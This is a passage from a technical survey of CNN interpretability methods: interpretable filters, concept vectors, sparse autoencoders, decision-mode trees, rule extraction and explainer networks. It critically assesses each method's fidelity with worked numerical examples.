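where Z makes the probabilities of all training feature maps add up to one for each template. With the authors' settings, all n² + 1 templates are equally likely beforehand. The filter loss is minus the mutual information between feature maps and templates:

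Loss = − Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) · log( p(x|T) / p(x) )

with the outer sum over templates and the inner one over feature maps. Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells you about another. Here it is high if the feature map makes clear which template applies. Zhang and colleagues show that minimising the loss reduces two kinds of uncertainty: whether the image belongs to the filter's category, and where in the image the part is. During training, they assign each filter to the category whose images activate it most. On images of that category, the loss pulls the map towards the template at its strongest activation, and on all other images towards the template for absence.

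The method also adds a mask. For each image, the network finds the strongest activation in the filter's activation map, multiplies the map by the template centred there, and sets negative values to zero. This removes all activations far from the peak, both in training and in later use.

Both the loss and the mask assume that a part produces one peak. Zhang and colleagues reason that a pattern repeated across an object is more likely to be a texture than a part, and they expect the left and right eyes to get separate filters. They also assume that each image contains one object and that categories don't share parts. These assumptions suit parts such as heads and tails better than textures such as stripes. A filter that responded all over a zebra would fit no template, and the mask would delete most of its output. Zhang and colleagues leave filters for textures and shared parts to future work.

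One test of the filters measured how often a filter's strongest region overlapped its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2. In VGG-16 networks that each recognised one kind of animal, the average rose from 0.495 for the ordinary networks to 0.770 for the modified ones. In AlexNet, it rose from 0.348 to 0.654. These measurements were taken after masking, however, which removes stray activations only from the modified networks.

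Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, an extended version of the study, separate the effect of the loss from that of the mask. They report how much the distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the head varies between images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. They also report how much of a filter's activation lies near its peak before masking. These are the averages for VGG-16 on six kinds of animal:

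| Version of VGG-16 | Variation in distance | Activation near the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.139 | not reported |
| With an extra ordinary layer | 0.125 | not reported |
| With the mask only | 0.094 | 37.0% |
| With the mask and the filter loss | 0.096 | 56.6% |

The mask accounts for the whole improvement in location. The loss concentrates the activations, but over 40% of the activation is still outside the area around the peak, and the mask removes it.

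A consistent filter also isn't necessarily one that people can name. Zhang and colleagues write that most of these filters may describe regions without names, such as the area where the torso meets the tail. Labelling the filters by hand, they assigned 36.5% of those in the bird network to the torso, 21.2% to the neck and 19.2% to the head. In the cat network, they assigned 55.8% to the eyes. An explanation based on these filters would list a few parts many times, so one would have to add up the filters that share a name.

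The modification's effect on accuracy depends on the task. When VGG-16 told one kind of animal from everything else, its accuracy on the same six kinds fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, more than tripling the error rate. When it told the six kinds apart, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make the rest of the learning easier, but the modified network also had an extra convolutional layer, which could have helped too. Zhang and colleagues also report that the modified networks were usually less robust to adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong prediction, because they ignore textures.

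The method also fits poorly with residual networks such as ResNet, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. A feature map then contains patterns from several filters, even if the loss has limited the newest filter to a single part. Zhang and colleagues left residual networks out of their experiments for this reason. This restriction is serious because skip connections are standard in later image networks. Network Dissection works on residual networks, and found more distinct concepts in ResNet-152 than in any other network it was tried on.

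### Directions learned from labelled examples

A filter is a direction in activation space with a weight of 1 for that filter and 0 for all the others. In the rotation experiment, random directions rarely matched a concept, but one can search for a direction that does. Kim and colleagues use labelled examples to find the directions that TCAV relies on, called concept activation vectors.

A linear classifier is trained to separate the activations of striped images from those of other images. The vector for stripes is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. A simpler version subtracts the average activations of the other images from those of the striped ones. If the averages for two filters are (5, 2) with stripes and (1, 2) without, the vector is (4, 0), so only the first filter contributes. The dot product of the vector and the gradient of the zebra score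 measures how sensitive one prediction is to stripes.

The vector depends on which examples the analyst collects. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that the vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, so collecting four times as many halves the typical error. More examples don't always make the TCAV score more stable, because the score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive. If a concept has no real influence, its estimated sensitivity varies around zero, and the sign remains random however many examples the analyst uses.

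Weak influences are almost as much of a problem, because their estimated sign is often wrong. Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity estimated from N examples as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N, so the probability of a positive sign is Φ(√N·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 0.02σ, 400 examples give the right sign only 66% of the time, and it takes 10,000 to reach 98%. Two analysts using different random images could easily disagree about whether a weak concept counted for or against the same prediction.

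Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. They divide each image's sensitivity by its estimated standard error and apply Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to the result. Under their model, this gives the probability that the concept's true effect on that image is positive, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. The usual approach is to split the examples into batches, compute a vector from each, and average the TCAV scores. They show that a single vector computed from all the examples can match that procedure's average result with no more variance.

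Schnoor and colleagues tested this on bird photographs with a ResNet-18, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 fresh draws of the examples per setting. The variance of the vectors fell roughly as predicted, and standard TCAV was consistently the least stable method. However, even a very stable vector can represent something other than the attribute it is named after, and adding examples doesn't fix this. Some attributes are much more common in some species than in others, so an attribute's vector may partly point towards those species. When they compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, the share of images with a positive sensitivity sometimes changed considerably.

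### Directions learned without labels

Sparse autoencoders, like factorisation methods, learn directions without being given a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few components at a time. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + z₁·v₁ + z₂·v₂ + … + z_L·v_L

where each v is a learned direction, each z is the strength of that direction in the image, and b is a constant. The strengths are called latents. There are usually more of them than there are activations in x, but training forces most of them to be zero for any one image, either through a penalty or by keeping only the largest few. This is meant to undo superposition. In the example with two filters, an autoencoder with three latents could give wheels, fur and petals a direction each.

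The directions don't necessarily match human concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list several kinds of mismatch. One concept may be split among several latents, a general latent may miss cases that a more specialised one covers, and concepts that often occur together may merge.

Klotz and colleagues measured how well latents matched labels on bird photographs with annotated attributes and on everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each attribute, they looked for the latent that was active on the images with the attribute and inactive on the rest. They scored each match by F1, which is high only if the latent is active on most images with the attribute and few without it. They also tried groups of up to three latents, counting a group as active if any member was. Suppose 100 birds have striped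 bellies. One latent is active on 50 birds, 45 of them striped, which gives an F1 of 0.60. Another is active on 40 different birds, 36 of them striped. As a group, they are active on 81 of the 100 striped birds and 9 others, which raises F1 to 0.85.

Groups of latents did consistently better than single latents, as expected if concepts are split across several latents. But every type of autoencoder scored well below a linear classifier trained on the labels for each attribute. The activations therefore contained information that the autoencoders only partly recovered as separate latents. This favours concept vectors when the analyst already knows which concepts to look for, because training such a classifier is one way to compute them.

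A latent can also match an attribute because it responds to something that often appears with that attribute. To check, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a solid or a spotted breast. They tested whether the matching latents switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. Adding more latents did not reliably help. For one common type of autoencoder, matches on the bird photographs improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. They recommend autoencoders of moderate size. They also found that a popular score for whether each latent has a single meaning hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, which casts doubt on earlier claims based on that score.

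These results come from CLIP and DINOv2, which in this study were vision transformers rather than CNNs. The method works on any vector of activations, but these results don't show how well it would recover parts and textures from a CNN.

### What a label shows

A filter labelled "head" may not have affected a given prediction, and the same is true of concept vectors and latents. IoU, F1 and the accuracy of the classifier behind a concept vector all measure whether a network encodes a concept. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish this from whether the network uses the concept for a prediction. The test with edited birds has the same limit, because it shows that a latent responds to spots but involves no species classifier whose score could change.

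Zhang and Zhu describe a CNN that had learned to detect whether the person in a photograph was wearing lipstick. Covering the mouth, or pasting in a different one, hardly changed the lipstick score, because the network relied on features around the eyes that often accompany lipstick. A filter in such a network could outline mouths perfectly while contributing almost nothing to the lipstick score.

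## Summarising the reasons for predictions as trees and rules

Even when every filter has a name, explaining one VGG-16 prediction takes a list of up to 512 contributions, and each photograph gets a different list. Zhang and colleagues wanted to condense these lists into a few typical reasons for each category. One reason might apply to standing birds of various species, and another to a single species in a particular pose. They call a typical reason a decision mode and arrange the modes in a tree, with the most general ones at the top and the reasons for single photographs at the bottom.

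The name "decision tree" is slightly misleading, because the nodes only group similar reasons for predictions the CNN has already made, as in hierarchical clustering. In an ordinary decision tree, each node tests something about the input, and the results determine the class.

### Building the tree

Zhang and colleagues start from a CNN trained with the filter loss, so that each filter in the top layer responds mainly to one part. They then simplify the sum of contributions to one weight and one activation per filter:

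y ≈ g(1)·x(1) + g(2)·x(2) + … + g(D)·x(D) + b

Here x(d) is the activation of filter d summed over all positions, and g(d) is its gradient averaged over all positions. (Each also contains a scaling factor, and these cancel when the two are multiplied.) Zhang and colleagues justify using the average gradient by noting that each filter has only one activation peak. But the gradient that matters is then the one at the peak, which can differ from the average. If a filter is active at only one position, with activation 10 and gradient 0.5, and its average gradient is 0.1, its exact contribution is 5 but its simplified contribution is 1.

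Each training photograph of the category becomes a leaf, described by its list of gradients scaled to length one. At first, every leaf hangs directly from the root. The algorithm then repeatedly takes two of the root's children and puts them under a new node, which takes their place. It works out the new node's decision mode in two steps:

1. It finds the direction ḡ that is most similar, by total cosine similarity, to the gradients of all photographs under the node. Since these gradients have length one, ḡ is their sum, rescaled to length one.
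2. It chooses which filters to keep. Each filter gets a switch α(d), which is 1 or 0. The algorithm sets the switches and the constant b to minimise the average squared error in the predicted scores, plus a small penalty for every filter kept.

The weights of the mode are w(d) = α(d)·ḡ(d), and its predicted score for a photograph is w(1)·x(1) + … + w(D)·x(D) + b.

The toy network from earlier shows why it matters which nodes the algorithm merges. The standing bird had gradients of 6 for the head and −3 for the wing, and the flying bird had −2 and 2. Scaled to length one, these are (0.89, −0.45) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the algorithm merged the two birds, the shared direction would be (0.59, 0.81), so both parts would count in favour of "bird", although in each photograph one of them counts against it. A second standing bird with a larger head activation would have the same gradients as the first,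 so merging those two would lose nothing.

To decide which nodes to merge and when to stop, Zhang and colleagues maximise

E = [ Π P(xᵢ) / Π Q(xᵢ) ] · exp(−β·|V|)

where the products run over all training photographs of the category. Q is the starting tree, P is the current one, and |V| is the number of nodes directly under the root. P(xᵢ) measures how clearly the tree recognises photograph i as a member of the category:

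P(xᵢ) = exp(γ·h(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(γ·h(xⱼ))

The sum runs over all training photographs, including those of other things. The term h(xᵢ) is the score predicted by the best-matching node under the root, and γ is a scaling constant.

The first factor of E, the product of the P values, falls when merging makes the category harder to recognise, and the second rises when there are fewer nodes. With β set to 1, as in the experiments, each merger multiplies the second factor by e, or about 2.7. Merging two nodes therefore raises E as long as the product of the P values stays above 1/e, or about 37%, of its previous value. At each step, the algorithm merges the pair with the largest gain in log E per photograph involved, and it stops when no merger would raise E. It never undoes a merger, so it may miss the best tree.

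### Reading the reasons for a new photograph

To explain a new photograph, one computes its gradients and starts at the root. At each level, one moves to the child whose weights are most similar to these gradients. The resulting path gives a series of explanations, from general to specific. At any node on the path, the contributions are

filter d: ρ(d) = w(d)·x(d)

part m: the sum of ρ(d) over all filters assigned to part m

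The weights come from the node, and the activations come from the photograph. Two birds under the same node share the same weights, so their contributions differ only if the filters activate with different strengths.

Zhang and colleagues assigned filters to parts by hand for one dataset. For the other two, they named each filter after the nearest landmark. In the largest set of bird photographs, the only landmarks were the breast, forehead, nape and tail, so a filter that responded to feet or wings had to take one of these four names. A large contribution from the "breast" may therefore come partly from filters that respond to something else.

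The tree is of limited use for explaining a single prediction. Finding the right node requires the photograph's own gradients, which are also enough to compute each part's contribution directly. That explanation would be just as short, because it would list the same few parts, and it would not use weights from other photographs. The tree does add a catalogue of the network's typical reasons, which lets people see whether a prediction follows a common pattern.

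### How well the tree matches the network

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, VGG-16 and two smaller VGG networks. They trained each network to distinguish images of one category from random images. The categories were 30 kinds of animal from the ILSVRC Animal-Part dataset, six from PASCAL-Part, and birds, with all 200 species in the CUB200-2011 dataset treated as one category.

Their main measure of accuracy, which they call fitness, compares the filter contributions given by a node with those computed from the photograph's own gradients. For each filter, one divides the smaller amount by the larger. If the node gives a filter 2 and the photograph's own gradients give it 4, the result is 0.5. A filter that the node leaves out, or gives the wrong sign, counts as zero. The results for VGG-16 on the 30 animals were:

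| Layer of the tree | Average number of nodes | Fit of filter contributions | Classification accuracy | Error in predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd (just below the root) | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% | 0.052 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 0.30 | 89.0% | 0.064 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% | 0.063 |
| 50th | 236.5 | 0.52 | 88.6% | 0.049 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% | 0.034 |
| Leaves | one per photograph | 1.00 | 87.8% | 0.00 |

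A person could study about five modes per animal, but their contributions poorly match those of individual photographs. With about 400 modes the match is much better, but few people would read them all. The fit of 1.00 at the leaves is guaranteed, because each leaf is a photograph's own list of gradients. It also doesn't test the shortcut of averaging gradients, since both sides of the comparison use it.

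The low fit is partly deliberate, because nodes near the top leave out filters that matter little. Each omission counts as zero, however small the filter's contribution. The figure of 0.23 therefore reflects both harmless omissions and real errors, in unknown proportions. The fit just below the root was better for the other three networks, between 0.33 and 0.47.

The tree's classification accuracy is much closer to the CNN's, which was 96.7%. But accuracy measures how often the tree's answers match the correct labels, so it doesn't show that the tree works like the network. With one of the smaller VGG networks, the tree was more accurate than the CNN on birds (97.2% against 96.0%). When the tree classifies a photograph correctly and the network doesn't, the tree is not faithfully summarising the network.

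Accuracy also falls towards the leaves, although the contributions fit better there. Zhang and colleagues explain that their method finds modes shared by photographs of the category and ignores all other photographs. With hundreds of modes, at least one can probably give a high score to a photograph of something else.

The error in the last column is a closer test because it compares the tree's score with the network's. The published paper divides this error by the range between the lowest and highest scores. The preprint divides it by the highest score but reports the same numbers, so their exact scale is uncertain.

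A separate test of part contributions gave impressive results. For VGG-16 on the bird dataset, the average error just below the root was 0.013, or 1.3% of the average score. The breast had the largest error, at 0.028, and the forehead the smallest, at 0.004. The "true" contribution is again the fall in the score after deleting the part's filters. Both the preprint and the published version from Zhang and colleagues define the error as

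average(estimated contribution − true contribution) / average(y)

This difference keeps its sign, so errors can cancel. If the tree overestimated the breast's contribution by 5 in one photograph and underestimated it by 5 in the next, the error would be zero. Errors can also cancel within a part, because its contribution is a sum over many filters. Such cancellation may explain why the part errors are about 1% while the fit is only 0.21 for the same network and dataset. The low part errors are good evidence that the tree has little bias on average, but weak evidence that it is right about any one photograph.

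### Turning filters into true-or-false statements

A decision mode also can't represent the absence of a part as a reason for a prediction, because a filter that doesn't fire has an activation of zero and contributes nothing, whatever its weight. Logical rules can include absence as a condition by requiring a filter to be off.

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) replaces the upper part of a trained CNN with rules about its filters. For each image, a filter counts as true if the sum of the absolute activations in its feature map is higher than that filter's average over the training images, and as false otherwise. A standard decision-tree algorithm then learns to predict the class the CNN chose from these true and false values. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, and the path that an image follows is its explanation.

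Townsend and colleagues used photographs of five kinds of road scene and trained a VGG-16 on each of the ten possible sets of three. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, they extracted 25 rules that use only 33 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer. They labelled filters by looking at the ten images that activated each one most strongly. With these labels, one rule classifies a scene as a street if there is a crowd and no grass. Another classifies a scene as a desert road if there is grass but none of three kinds of tree feature.

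The second rule offers a reason why both the CNN and the rules misclassified one forest road as a desert road. The road had grass beside it and, Townsend and colleagues suggest, too few trees to activate the tree filters.

Some labels were much less clear. One filter responded to images with cars, a lake or planks of wood in the middle, and Townsend and colleagues settled on the label "TreesMisc". A rule that mentions this filter is logically precise, but a reader learns little from it.

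*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) uses a similar method with a different rule learner. The rules can have exceptions, as in "birds fly unless they are penguins". A rule might classify a room as a bathroom if a bathtub filter is on and a bed filter is off, unless another condition holds.

Padalkar and colleagues also automate the labels. For each filter, they take the ten images with the strongest response, keep the region where the filter fired, and measure how much of it each annotated object covers. The label includes every object that scores close enough to the best one, so if cabinets score 0.5, a door 0.4 and a drawer 0.1, the filter may get the label "cabinets door". Longer labels matched new images more often, but a match only required at least one of the named objects to be visible. A label with more names is therefore harder to prove wrong and less informative.

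### What the rules lose

In this field, fidelity usually means the share of images for which the rules and the CNN give the same answer. Padalkar and colleagues compared the two systems on photographs of rooms and German road signs. The size of a rule set is the total number of conditions in it.

| Classes | CNN accuracy | NeSyFOLD accuracy | ERIC fidelity | NeSyFOLD fidelity | ERIC size | NeSyFOLD size |
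|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 92% | 89% | 93% | 52 | 28 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 84% | 82% | 85% | 118 | 49 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 171 | 131 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 42% | 39% | 46% | 208 | 131 |
| 43 road signs | 98% | 75% | 73% | 75% | 626 | 418 |

NeSyFOLD's rules are short and usually agree with the network when there are two types of room to classify, but with ten types they disagree with it on more than half of the photographs. In those cases, the rule that fired can't explain the network's prediction.

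Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to binarising, which turns activations into true or false. A filter just above its threshold and a filter at ten times its threshold both become "true", although the network may treat them very differently. More classes need more filters, and each filter loses information when it is binarised.

The loss of accuracy is hard to predict even when the number of classes stays the same. In Townsend and colleagues' experiments, the rules for desert roads, forest roads and highways were 81.4% accurate on test images, compared with 81.5% for the CNN. For driveways, forest roads and streets, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 69.6%. The average loss on validation images was about 10 percentage points with the best settings. Replacing more than one layer with rules lowered accuracy further and made the rule sets grow exponentially.

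One remedy is to train the network so that each class depends on a few strongly active filters. Padalkar and colleagues also tried this, and for the road signs it raised average fidelity to 85% and cut the number of conditions to 99, although results varied a lot between runs.

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, prepare the filters during training to be binarised. They choose a few filters for each class, either the most active or at random. An extra loss pushes the outputs of those filters towards 1 on images of the class and the outputs of all other filters towards 0. Compared with the earlier training method, the rules were 9% more accurate and 53% shorter on average, and their accuracy came within 3% of the CNN's.

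This narrows the gap, but it may make the explanations less meaningful. The loss rewards a filter for being on in every bathroom photograph, whether or not a bathtub is visible. A filter that did this perfectly would detect bathrooms, and the rule "it is a bathroom because the bathroom filter is on" would not explain the prediction.

High fidelity also doesn't show that the rules capture the network's reasons. The rule learner uses only which filters tend to be on for each class, not the weights above the last convolutional layer. Suppose a CNN recognises bathrooms by their tiles, and its upper layers ignore the bathtub filter. If bathtubs appear in the same photographs as tiles, a rule about bathtubs could reproduce all the CNN's answers. Agreement on answers therefore can't establish Townsend and colleagues' claim that their rules faithfully represent how the CNN "thinks". The rules also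 don't measure how much each concept contributed, so a reader can learn that the crowd mattered but not how much.

Some newer systems avoid this problem by letting the tree or the rules make the decision. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, put a sparse decision tree on top of convolutional layers. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* describes a transformer in which rules make the final decision, with accuracy 5.14% better than the standard version's. The rules in such a model are the real reasons for its final step, but they don't explain the original network.

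### Recurring patterns of contributions

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) leaves the network unchanged and again uses signed contributions. Its method, CODEC, looks for groups of channels (filters) that tend to contribute together. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' search for decision modes, but an image can involve several of these channel groups at once instead of belonging to a single decision mode.

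The main experiments use ResNet-50, a CNN with the skip connections that the filter loss can't handle. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Melander and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a hidden layer and sum the values over all positions to get each channel's contribution to the score of the predicted class. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these contributions, whereas most earlier work used activations. Each direction it learns is a contribution mode, which is a set of channel weights, and the matching latent is the strength of that mode in an image. On average across layers, the autoencoder captured 85% of the variance in the contributions.

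At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Many active channels therefore had little effect on the predicted score, which should help keep explanations short. Positive and negative contributions also became easier to separate in later layers. In early layers, a channel that strongly raised the score at some positions usually strongly lowered it at others, so much of its effect cancelled out in its total contribution.

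A unit's contribution need not equal the effect of removing it, as in the toy network, so Melander and colleagues go too far in describing contributions as a direct causal measure. Their interventions are better evidence of a causal role. For each ImageNet class, they found the mode whose strength correlated best with the class, then either removed its most heavily weighted channels or kept only those.

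For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, selected from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. With only the selected channels kept, the network could still recognise black widows but little else. Across all 1,000 classes, modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on activations, and removing fewer channels was enough to disable a class. The tests drew on the same set of photographs as the search for modes, which may make both kinds of mode look better than they are but should affect the comparison between them less.

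The difference was especially clear in a vision transformer, although interventions had weaker effects there than in ResNet-50. In the later layers, removing the units most active for a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. Modes based on contributions did not have this problem.

These interventions show that a group of channels matters to a class, but not what the group detects. A high correlation with "black widow", for example, could come from channels that respond to legs, a red marking or a web. To find out, Melander and colleagues trace each mode's contribution back to the pixels and look at the highlighted regions. Two modes linked to "violin" seemed to respond to features such as shiny wood and hands, and they highlighted similar features in photographs from other classes. A person still has to name the features, and the paper reports no test of whether different people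 would choose the same names.

CODEC also leaves out evidence against the predicted class. It computes negative contributions, but its analysis of modes uses only the positive ones. In the toy example of the standing bird, it would keep the head's 8 points and drop the wing's −2, so the explanation would add up to 8 although the score rose by only 6 from its baseline.

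## Dividing a score among concepts with a second network

Photographs under one node of Zhang and colleagues' tree share a single set of weights, which fits individual photographs poorly. Chen and colleagues train a second network to produce separate weights for each photograph. They call this network the explainer and the network it explains the performer.

The terms come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which attached an explainer to a trained CNN "like an appendix". The explainer converted the CNN's mixed feature maps into maps of single parts, then rebuilt the CNN's later layers from them, but it did not divide the score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept the two networks separate because training a CNN to have interpretable filters can make it a worse classifier, whereas attaching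 a second network leaves the CNN unchanged. Chen and colleagues give the same reason.

### How the explainer learns

The method needs a trained performer, some images and a detector for each of n concepts. The detectors can be the performer's own filters or other outputs that share its lower layers. For an image I, the explainer fills in the weights of the sum introduced earlier:

score(I) ≈ a₁(I)·y₁ + a₂(I)·y₂ + … + aₙ(I)·yₙ + b

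As before, yᵢ is the strength of concept i, such as the summed activation of a head filter, and aᵢ(I)·yᵢ is its contribution to the score. The explainer computes the weights aᵢ(I) separately for each image, while b is the same for all images.

The explainer learns by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. The distillation loss for one image is

L = (score(I) − Σ aᵢ(I)·yᵢ − b)²

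If the performer's score is 10 and the explainer's sum is 8, the loss is 4. Training uses no class labels, because the explainer should reproduce the performer's mistakes too.

### Why matching the score does not settle the division

Suppose the score is 10, b is 0, and two concepts have strengths 2 and 4. All of these weights fit exactly:

| Weights | Contribution of concept 1 | Contribution of concept 2 | Sum |
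|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| (3, 1) | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The distillation loss is zero in each row, and for any other pair of weights with 2a₁ + 4a₂ = 10. It therefore can't be used to choose between these explanations, even though concept 2 contributes nothing to the score in the first row and most of it in the second.

A second image would determine the weights if both images had to share them. If its strengths are 3 and 1 and its score is also 10, only the weights (3, 1) fit both images. But the explainer can give each image different weights, so it can give the second image (0, 10), which also fit, and leave the first image with any row of the table. In practice, one network computes all the weights, so similar images will tend to get similar ones. That narrows the choice, but because of how the explainer generalises, not how the performer reached its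 score.

Even much stricter additive models have a version of this problem. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reviews models in which each term depends on a single input. Adding a constant to one term and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. If the inputs are correlated, one input can also substitute for another. In an artificial dataset with a known formula, a model using only the three inputs that directly affected the outcome had a test error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with a correlated input raised the error only to 0.539. Animal parts are correlated too, since a photograph that shows a dog's eyes usually shows its nose.

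Bias-interpreting, the tendency to explain a score with very few concepts, occurs when training settles on a solution like the one in the first row. Chen and colleagues compare it to overfitting. But a short list of filters isn't necessarily wrong. If the performer ignored concept 2, (5, 0) would be the right answer, and we could not tell that from the distillation loss either.

### Adding prior weights

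Chen and colleagues therefore add a second loss that pulls the explainer's weights a towards a rough estimate w, which they call the prior weights:

Loss = L + (β/√t) · D(a, w)

Here t counts the passes through the training images, and the constant β sets the strength of the pull. The pull falls to half its initial strength by the fourth pass and to a tenth by the hundredth. D measures the difference between the two lists of weights after both are rescaled, so it depends only on the proportions within each list. If all weights must be positive, each list is rescaled to add up to one and D is the cross-entropy. Otherwise, each list is rescaled to length one and D is the squared distance.

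The prior weights come from the performer's gradients in one of two ways. When the concepts are the performer's own filters, a filter's prior weight is the gradient of the score with respect to its activations, summed over all positions. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the average gradient that the decision trees use.

When the concepts are other outputs of the same network, Chen and colleagues look at a layer that all the outputs share. They work out what would happen if its activations moved slightly in the direction that raises concept i fastest. The prior weight is the resulting change in the score divided by the change in the concept:

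wᵢ = (∇score · ∇yᵢ) / ‖∇yᵢ‖²

Suppose the shared layer has only two activations. The "young" score falls by 2 when the first activation rises by 1, and rises by 1 when the second rises by 1. The "gray hair" score rises by 1 when either activation rises by 1. Raising both activations by 0.1 therefore lowers "young" by 0.1 and raises "gray hair" by 0.2, so the prior weight of gray hair is −0.1/0.2 = −0.5.

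*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for the effect of a single concept and discusses how to handle several overlapping ones. In one example, the output is x₀ + x₁, concept A is x₀, and concept B is x₀ + 0.1x₁. Taken one at a time, the concepts get weights of 1 and about 1.09. With x₀ = x₁ = 1, their contributions add up to 2.2, although the output is 2. Solving for both concepts together gives weights of −9 and 10, which reproduce the output exactly but treat A as strongly lowering it. On real data, Bai and colleagues found that the one-at-a-time weights agreed better with human labels.

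Chen and colleagues call their prior weights inaccurate and let the pull toward them fade so that later training can concentrate on the distillation loss. But that loss only improves how well the total matches the score. In the example with strengths 2 and 4, if the prior weights are equal, weights of 1.67 each have the right proportions and give contributions of 3.3 and 6.7, which add up to the score of 10. Both losses are then as low as they can be, so the distillation loss would not change this division after the pull has faded. For any image where the signs allow it, a perfectly trained explainer could therefore return each filter's gradient times its activation, rescaled to match the score.

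In the appendix to the 2018 preprint, Chen and colleagues criticise the decision trees for treating a filter's gradient as its importance. They call this assumption "quite problematic" for explaining a single image and acceptable only for summarising many images, yet their own explainer starts from it.

### Explaining animals by their parts

The first experiment used AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. Chen and colleagues trained one network of each type for each of six animals in PASCAL-Part, which makes 24 performers, each of which distinguished its animal from random images. The concepts were the filters in the top convolutional layer, 256 in AlexNet and 512 in the others. People named each filter once by looking at what activated it, and the contributions of filters with the same name were added together. For one photograph of a bird, the explanation was:

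- torso 47.4%
- head 17.8%
- joint of head and torso 15.1%
- joint of body and tail 10.1%
- wing 7.1%
- legs and feet 2.5%

Every part in these explanations counts in favour of the animal because the explainer was designed that way. Chen and colleagues reasoned that detecting a part must support detecting the whole animal, so they set negative prior weights to zero and gave the explainer a final step that outputs only positive weights. The filter activations can't be negative either. In the toy network, the wing lowered the standing bird's score, and an explainer of this kind could not have shown that.

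Negative contributions can be the most useful part of an explanation. *CE-FAM* (2025), a later paper on a concept-based method, describes a photograph of an indigo bunting that ResNet-50 mistook for a goldfinch. The concept "yellow", typical of goldfinches, made a large negative contribution to the "indigo bunting" score.

The explainers were nearly as accurate as the performers. The first row below gives the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for ordinary networks on the same task:

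| Accuracy (%) | AlexNet | VGG-M | VGG-S | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.4 | 96.8 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Performer, trained with part filters | 93.9 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| Explainer | 92.6 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

The comparison slightly favours the explainers, because Chen and colleagues chose the score threshold that made each explainer most accurate. On average, the explainer's score differed from the performer's by about 4% to 5% of the range of scores.

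The table also weakens the main argument for a separate explainer. Adding the explainer did not reduce the performers' accuracy, but learning filters that the explainer could use had already reduced it by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

A more direct test compares each part's estimated contribution with its "true" contribution, which Chen and colleagues define by deleting the part's filters and rescaling the resulting drops in the score. They report this test only for dogs. The error is the average absolute difference between the two contributions, divided by the average score, so overestimates and underestimates can't cancel out as they could in the test of the trees.

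| Error for dogs | Eye | Mouth and nose | Ear | Torso | Leg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation loss only | 0.399 | 0.267 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.084 | 0.164 |
| With prior, β = 10 | 0.202 | 0.140 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| With prior, β = 25 | 0.181 | 0.153 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.089 |

The prior reduced the average error from 0.164 to 0.089 with the best value of β, or to 0.100 with the value that Chen and colleagues used for their other animal results. These errors are averages over five parts. With the best β, they add up to 0.44 of the average score. If the estimated and true contributions both sum to roughly the score, overestimates and underestimates are about equal, so half of that total, or about 22% of the score, went to the wrong parts, compared with about 41% without the prior.

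This is a real improvement, but it's unclear how much of it came from the explainer. If no ReLU switched on or off when filters were deleted, each filter's gradient times its activation would predict the fall in the score exactly. The prior therefore already gives the explainer an advantage in this test, and the stronger prior did better on average. There is no comparison with the prior weights alone, rescaled to add up to the score. If they did equally well, the second network would be unnecessary.

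### Measuring how evenly the explainer spreads the score

In the preprint, Chen and colleagues also measured bias-interpreting directly. They took the absolute contribution of each filter as a share cᵢ of the total and computed the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ cᵢ · ln cᵢ

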